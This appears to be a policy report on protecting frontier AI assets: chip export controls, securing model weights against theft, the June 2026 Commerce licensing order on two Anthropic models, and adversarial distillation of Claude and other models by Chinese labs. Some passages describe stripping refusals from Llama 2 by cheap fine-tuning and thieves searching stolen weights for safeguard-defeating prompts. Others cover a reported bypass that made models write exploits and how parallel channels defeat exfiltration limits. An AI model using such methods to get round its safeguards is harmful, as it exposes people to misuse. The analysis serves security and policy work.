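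Secrecy works less well if the rival's compute is growing. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent technique becomes easier to notice in larger runs. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would be unlikely to miss it for long. A rival that obtains more chips would therefore rediscover some of the leader's ideas sooner. Chip controls help protect algorithmic secrets by delaying that rediscovery.

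### How falling training costs weaken chip controls

More efficient training weakens the controls in another way. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a rule that forbids training runs above a fixed amount of compute. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models without exceeding the limit, so governments would have to keep lowering it. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, compute controls would probably stop working.

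Export controls weaken in the same way. Suppose a model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and a Chinese developer can use only about 760, the most the remote-access rule allows in one data centre without a licence. The table shows how long it would be, at several of the estimated rates, before 760 chips could train an equally capable model just as quickly.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 760 chips suffice |
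|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 10.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 1.2 |

The lower rows may understate how long the rival would have to wait. Epoch AI thinks training on the outputs of stronger models could explain part of such rapid falls, and a developer can do that only if someone else has already built the stronger model. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves as fast for small runs as for large ones. Working from the first version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as developers scaled up, but only about every 13 months at a small, fixed amount of compute. The rival in the example would wait about four years at the first rate and about seven and a half at the second. Most of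 the improvement behind even the slower rate came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers.

Models are getting cheaper to run as well as to train. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about five- to tenfold a year because of better algorithms, better hardware and competition. A rival with few chips for inference can therefore serve more users each year at the same quality.

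The rival still won't have the best model of the day, because the leader has the better algorithms too and usually more chips each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if compute for the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times the compute used when the report appeared. Chip controls may therefore keep a rival behind the frontier long after it has gained any particular capability they once denied it.

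Scale-dependent techniques widen the gap at the frontier. Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. Using the slopes that Gundlach's team measured, the larger developer's lead in effective compute would grow from ten times to about 24 times. Effective compute here means the LSTM compute that each developer would need to match its results. Both have the same algorithm, but the one with more chips gains more from it. The effect is similar to that of the capped formula in the earlier worked example, but less abrupt, because the smaller developer still gains something.

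Some techniques favour the smaller developer instead. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text before training helps when compute is scarce and does harm when there is enough of it. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency unrelated to a developer's stock of chips. Microsoft, which mostly trained small models, got about 60 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Within a single company, one model could be over 40 times as efficient as another. A developer short of chips could therefore close much of the gap by specialising in small models. This would help much less at the frontier, where compute explained most of the top model's performance and its share was growing.

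## The case for guarding closed model weights

A developer with few chips may gain little from a stolen training method, because it still has to train a model. If it steals weights instead, it gets a model that is already trained. The argument for guarding weights applies only to closed models, because anyone can download the weights of open ones.

### One file from a whole training programme

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights because they combine everything that makes an advanced model hard to build. OpenAI used thousands of chip-years of computing to train GPT-4, at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. The developers also needed enormous amounts of text, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and the methods to train on it. A competitor would need all of this to reproduce the weights independently,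 but could avoid that work by stealing a copy of one file.

The thief then needs chips for inference, as well as the model's architecture, which determines how the numbers in the file fit together. The architecture is hard for a lab to hide. It takes up little space, many employees have to know it, and RAND thinks a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

Someone who runs stolen weights on chips the owner doesn't control also avoids the owner's safeguards, which can include separate filters for questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious accounts and user bans. The model's refusals of dangerous requests are trained into the weights, but further training can undo them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model using one chip and less than $200.

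Users of open-weight models can remove the refusals too, so a theft creates a new danger only to the extent that the stolen model can do things no open model can.

### Chips for running the copy

RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, someone who stole the weights could generate 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, for less than $500. Current models often cost more to use because they reason at length or work for hours on a task.

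Running a model requires enough chips to hold its weights in memory. Dean estimated the size of a frontier model at two terabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights would just fit on 25 chips. Four standard servers, with 32 chips in total, would leave room for the calculations. The roughly 760 H100s that one data centre may offer Chinese companies without an American licence could therefore run 23 copies. Each copy can answer many users at once, so 23 might be enough for an intelligence agency or a research group, though not for a popular chatbot.

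Harithas projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. If each had as much memory as an H100, 1 percent of them could run more than 1,400 copies of the model. Export controls on chips can therefore limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but they are unlikely to stop China from using one.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival an advantage only until it could have trained or downloaded an equally good model. Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. If an open-weight model catches up four months after a closed model's release, a thief who copies the closed model's weights on release day gains four months, and one who copies them two months later gains two. But if the lab had already used the model internally for six months before release, a thief who copied it at the start of that period would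 gain ten months. Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable to steal, and they are also the hardest for outsiders to know about.

Meanwhile the leader keeps improving. If its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, its newest model after four months will have about 2.5 times the effective compute of the stolen one. The thief can keep the copy useful longer by training it further, which takes much less compute than building a model from scratch.

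Even a few months with stolen weights can be long enough to do lasting harm. A thief could use a model that is good at finding unknown software flaws to collect a stock of them within weeks. Each flaw would stay useful until someone fixed it, even after the model was out of date. The model's owner can use it to find and fix the same flaws, so the harm depends partly on whether defenders started first.

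### What the file reveals about its recipe

A thief can read some of a model's design from the weight file, such as the number of layers, their width and the numerical precision. The file does not include the training text, the settings of the training run or the experiments that failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithmic insights, unlike weights, cannot be isolated in a single digital object, so a thief who has the weights still lacks much of the knowledge of how the model was made.

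If a lab trained its model on internal code and research notes, someone who steals the weights may be able to get the model to repeat some of that material. The thief can also train other models on the stolen model's answers, with no limit on the number of questions and no risk of losing an account. Finally, the thief can search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then try them on the owner's public service.

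### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the five-level scale that its later report adapted to insights. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it rated how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights was for five classes of attacker. It then assembled a set of protections to match each class.

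| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption of the weights where practical; a log of who uses sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
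| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, except for models in public use; eight independent layers |

The large size of a weights file makes it harder to steal. If a lab's hardware let only 100 kilobytes per second leave the machines that hold the weights, enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of text per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days. Copying out the kilobyte that Dean thought could hold a month's important algorithmic secrets would take a hundredth of a second.

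RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hinder legitimate use. A busy service must send much more than 100 kilobytes per second. If it had a hundred channels, each limited to that rate, a thief who could use them all at once could copy the whole file in a little over two days.

Some of the experts also said a lab could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some believed level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

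A single badly protected copy of the weights can make all the other precautions useless. Commercial models are especially exposed because their developers usually run them in several data centres and keep them connected to customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

### Defences in 2026 and the record of theft

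Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access. It designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded states that target the company specifically. That goal is closer to RAND's level 3 than to level 4. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers possibly had the basics in place.

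Experts' priorities for 2026 also suggest that the higher levels are still some way off. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked what the field most needed to do. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Confidential computing, in which chips keep the weights protected even while using them, came fourth. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights came eighth, two years after RAND had recommended developing a similar device. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and, as the paper acknowledges, may profit from the recommendations.

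The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known breach of 2026, in which Hacktron's researchers got into an OpenAI repository, exposed code but no weights. However, RAND counts one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both apparently spread from people who had legitimate access.

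As with algorithmic secrets, the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none occurred. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of top state operations they knew of never became public. But rivals may also have had little reason to steal weights when they could download a nearly equivalent model or train on a closed model's answers. The public record does not show whether thefts went undetected or were never attempted.

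### A stolen model that can do AI research

A stolen model is much more valuable if it can help build its successor. The thief then gets research labour as well as a finished product, so the weights partly substitute for talent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows roughly how far present models can do this. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

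*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference. A thief would need inference code to run a stolen model, but might be able to adapt the free software used to run open-weight models.

An agent with a 46 percent success rate would complete three such tasks in a row less than 10 percent of the time, if success on one did not affect the others. A thief would therefore still need people who could spot failures and decide what to try next. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgment. When interviewed about a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A thief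 with such a model might generate some algorithmic insights without stealing them.

There are two estimates of how much labour the agents replace. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents could do the work of 100 without them, so the agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

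The benefit of stealing such a model depends on which agents the rival already has. Suppose the rival's algorithms would become three times as efficient in a year without AI help, and the stolen model makes this progress 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the algorithms would be about eight times as efficient as at the start, instead of three times. But if the rival's existing agents already make progress 1.5 times as fast, its algorithms would have become 5.2 times as efficient anyway, and the theft makes them only about 1.55 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If an equally good open-weight model appears after four months, the gain from the theft by then is only about 16 percent.

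The agents also need a lot of compute. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 at customer prices, and Udinmwen reports daily bills of up to $23,000. At the median figure, a rival that gave the agents to 1,000 researchers would use about $600 million of compute in 250 working days. A thief would pay less, because list prices include the seller's margin, but the agents would compete with the thief's experiments for the same chips.

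The case for protection is much stronger for a future model that can do nearly all of a researcher's work. Suppose the leader has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of such a model, while a rival with 1,000 human researchers has enough to run 10,000. If each copy can do the work of one person, stealing the model gives the rival eleven times as much research labour as before. The leader still has about ten times as many copies, but they are no better than the rival's. The stolen model might also stay useful for longer than stolen models usually do, because the rival could use it to develop better ones and would not have to steal again. How far the rival could catch up would depend on how many chips it had for experiments as well as for running the copies.

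Fully automated AI research may be approaching quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced. The strongest security measures take years to prepare, so a lab can't wait for a fully automated researcher before it improves its security. The lab may also not know what a model can do until training ends, and by then a thief could have copied it.

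### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the American government's first attempt to control the export of model weights. It required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for trusted companies from the United States and close allies. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations, such as additions or multiplications). A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its top speed would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about a hundredth as many, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

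The rule exempted open weights, however much compute the developer had used. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could therefore have published them worldwide without one. The exemption is consistent with American export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a similar exception for widely disseminated software. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect an advantage that closed models still have. But when an open model is just as good, requiring a licence for the closed one protects very little.

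Like any fixed limit on training compute, the threshold would also have exempted increasingly capable models as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about a ninth as many two years later, and its developer could export the weights without a licence.

A licence requirement cannot stop thieves, who can ignore it. It can only influence where the owner keeps copies and who receives them, which may leave a thief fewer places to attack. The rule also did not stop foreigners from using a model over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) stresses that the rule controlled weights and not the models themselves.

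The control on weights never took effect in practice. The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

### The order of June 12, 2026

A year later the same administration went further than the rule it had abandoned. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a particular company privately that it needs a licence. Such letters are fairly common for chip exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related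 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The reported concern was that users could bypass the models' safeguards, not that anyone had stolen the weights. According to Mayer Brown, press reports said that an American company had told senior officials about a bypass that let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too.

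The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access. Anthropic said it had no technical means of blocking only foreign persons at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. A company with millions of users may know their email addresses and payment details but not their citizenship. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

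On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. His letter did not mention Fable 5. The government also approved Mythos 5 for use by a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

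The order would have done little to stop a thief who already had the weights, because a stolen copy does not depend on Anthropic's service. Better protection for the weights would not have fixed the safeguards. The order did show that controlling access by nationality can burden a lab, since for two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees needed a government licence to use models that their company had built.

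### Is answering a prompt an export?

Giving a foreign person the weights would probably count as an export. The dispute is over whether answering that person's questions also counts. The deemed export rule covers releases of technology or source code, but as Harvard Law Review notes, a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

BIS's earlier positions favour Anthropic. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Mayer Brown adds that the bill in Congress to give BIS power over remote access would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it.

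The government could argue that a model's answers gradually give away its technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a controlled release. The comparison is most useful for answers given to foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion applies to deemed exports but not to software sent abroad.

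The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item the government already controls. The user clearly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the question of what counts as a release. It would support limits on particular kinds of answers better than it supports the June order, which named two whole models and did not specify which controlled items they might help develop.

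The order's scope was also hard to reconcile with its stated legal basis. Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but he required a licence for people of every foreign nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that reason to restrict everyone else. The order's other basis was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

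Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The restrictions were lifted a week later, which restored access but left open whether Commerce could impose them again. Mayer Brown warns that, read broadly, the order might require any American company that sells AI services over the internet to get licences for its foreign customers and employees. The firm suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that developers would know before releasing a model whether it met them.

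## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer asks one model, the teacher, questions and trains another, the student, on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this authorized use from "adversarial" distillation, in which a competitor copies a model without permission.

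### From an answer to a trained model

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at arithmetic word problems. The developer asks the teacher what 12 pens cost if 3 cost $2. The teacher writes that 12 pens make four groups of three, and four times $2 is $8. The developer stores the question with the answer, checks the result if it can, and does the same for thousands of other problems.

The student then trains much as it did in pretraining, except that it now predicts the teacher's answer, one token at a time, given the question. If the student assigns the i-th token of the answer a probability pᵢ, training lowers the sum of −log pᵢ, which raises the probability of the whole answer. A student that gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.8 would reproduce the whole answer about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20), compared with about 36 percent at 0.95 per token. With enough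 varied examples, the student also gets better at problems it has never seen, because the same changes to its weights help with many of them.

A lab that distills its own model has an advantage because it can see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, while an outsider usually gets only the text.

Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Once they had the answers, they could reuse them without going back to OpenAI.

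A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some copiers have used Claude to grade answers, and others have used it to write tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on.

### What the answers carry

A copier can distil a model without obtaining its weights, training recipe, chips or staff, so distillation doesn't fall under any of the four assets. The copier still benefits from the compute, insights and labour that went into the original model, because the model's answers would be worse without them. The owner can't keep those answers secret because it sells them. Good security for weights therefore protects an unreleased model much better than one already on sale.

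Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answers and that the copier can check, such as writing code that passes a test. The Frontier Model Forum describes the loss of performance as minimal. Reuters reports that the process can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Both may be right, because a copy that needs only a few skills can come close to the original on those. A copier gets answers only to the questions it asks, and benchmarks may contain similar questions. According to ASIS International's summary, a White House memo of April 2026 said that the copies appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

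The copier also needs a capable student to start with. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer MiniMax. If we guess that each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the total is 26 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the 5.5 trillion on which the Olmo 3 team pretrained its larger model. Training that model on 26 billion more tokens would have taken about four and a half hours on 1,024 H100 chips, while its pretraining took more than six weeks. Collecting the answers is also cheap, because the teacher's owner supplies the chips. Generating them would cost the owner $130,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, and even at ten times that rate would cost less than half as much as Olmo 3.

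Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank that favours government action, repeats the point. On the figures above, a shortage of chips would do far more to limit the student's quality than to limit the number of answers its developer can gather. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute because the student makes many attempts at each task.

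Distillation also requires skilled staff to choose the questions, throw out bad answers and notice when training on one skill damages another. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that companies were building software to automate the process and that specialist workers were preparing the training material. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

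### The American companies' disclosures

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of a fourth campaign. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that this campaign targeted software engineering and the reasoning a model needs to work as an agent.

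| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

Anthropic said it identified the three labs with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

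Euronext reports that the Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could match. A single account might therefore look ordinary, and Anthropic searches for patterns across many accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

OpenAI and Google published their own evidence at about the same time as Anthropic's first disclosure (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models" and collect their outputs automatically (quoted in Just Security). In Senate testimony that April, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three.

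Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, and the company competes with those it accuses and has long supported chip controls. But its attributions are specific, and Chinese researchers' own papers have described training on American models' answers. The practice is almost certainly common. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to its effect, though. DeepSeek, the best known of the four companies, accounts for about one exchange in 300.

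The published papers also show how varied the practice is. In one from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents. GPT-4o was almost two years old, so they were trying to build a cheap specialised model rather than a frontier one. The US government is more worried about other work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had used the outputs of American models.

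### The White House and Moonshot

The Trump administration took up the companies' complaint on April 23, 2026. In a memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On July 22, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. On July 21, Treasury Secretary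 Scott Bessent had said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Such traces suggest copying, but text written by American models is now so common online that a developer can pick it up without querying the models.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the accusation would mean the company trained a frontier model in 15 days. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts also called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

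Xian's dates leave out an earlier period of access. The chronology in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* confirms that Fable was already in use before the order of June 12, two days after the Alibaba letter, that led Anthropic to switch it off. Fifteen days could also be enough for a late stage of training. Olmo 3's entire post-training took about nine days, and MiniMax needed only one to switch to a new teacher model. But no developer could pretrain and then tune a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in fifteen days. Moonshot may have used Fable to refine K3, but most of K3's abilities must have come from elsewhere, possibly including older American models.

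### Six companies in one advisory

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had together taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also repeat the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers.

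The advisory lists which American models each company used, and some of the entries are odd. It states that DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which were released in December 2024 and January 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of that September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek issued later, but neither model could have been used to train the original versions that made DeepSeek famous. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself released as an open-weight model.

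The agencies also call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. At the rates used above, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted would have cost under $2,000 to generate. DeepSeek used other American models too, but the larger omission is probably the cost of the research it did not have to do, which nobody has estimated.

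### Beijing's replies

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

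Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments, according to the American official who described the exchange to Reuters.

The ministry's charge of a double standard has some basis. In July it said that many American firms had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Fedasiuk, whose argument comes below, agrees that American frontier labs distill Chinese open-weight models. Hsiao adds that prominent American developers now build products on them (*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, 2026). But the two cases differ, because the developer of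 an open-weight model has invited others to use it, while Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The ministry's defence of the technique also doesn't address the American complaint, which is mainly about false accounts and broken terms.

### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS (2026) falls between these views, treating distillation as one of three ways China makes up for its lack of compute, along with espionage and getting more chips.

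The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* gives a reason for the official's view. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of copying and release explains this steady lag better than independent research does. But the lag could also stay steady without copying if effective compute grew at the same rate on both sides. If it grew fifteenfold a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's effective compute would stay about seven months behind.

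Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) argues the opposite in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He accepts that distillation helps Chinese labs get started on reasoning, but credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and considers Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents to be homegrown. He still wants to stop the copying, and expects this to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

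The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, assembled much of the evidence in its October 2026 report "Minding the Gap". The report's online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, adds up Anthropic's two disclosures to at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. It labels these claims as Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. It also traces where the copied abilities may end up, and finds documented use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models by the Chinese state but only indirect ties between the state and MiniMax and Moonshot.

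SCSP compares American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. It reads approximate values off a chart for six dates. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP warns that the narrower gap does not prove that copying caused it, since benchmark scores cannot separate what Chinese engineers worked out from what they copied.

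The dates count somewhat against the official's view. Most of the narrowing happened before 2025, while the agencies trace the campaigns back only to "at least late 2024", and the largest one Anthropic has reported took place in the spring of 2026. The gap widened during most of 2025, when several of the companies were copying on a large scale. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. On this evidence, distillation seems to have helped substantially, especially with coding and reasoning, but no one has shown that it was the main cause.

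A developer could measure the effect by training the same student twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. American defences may provide a rougher test. One source has blamed them for part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If the defences work and Chinese labs still keep up the pace, Fedasiuk will have been right.

### Making copying harder

A lab can check who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers exploited these routes most often. Students, independent researchers and small companies will bear most of the inconvenience, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous may lose access.

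Labs can also hide a model's reasoning and show users only the answer or a summary. The full reasoning is especially useful for training a copy because it demonstrates every step. But hiding it makes it harder for customers to spot the model's mistakes.

The three agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers these accounts receive to make the copies worse. Altering answers risks harming honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 95 percent of the copiers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 23,750 copiers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing it.

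### Contracts, secrets and sanctions

Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, so a copier who agreed to them has broken a contract, as Toner notes. An American company would have trouble collecting damages from a laboratory in Beijing that signed up under a false name. Violations are also hard to distinguish from standard industry practice, according to Fortune (2026).

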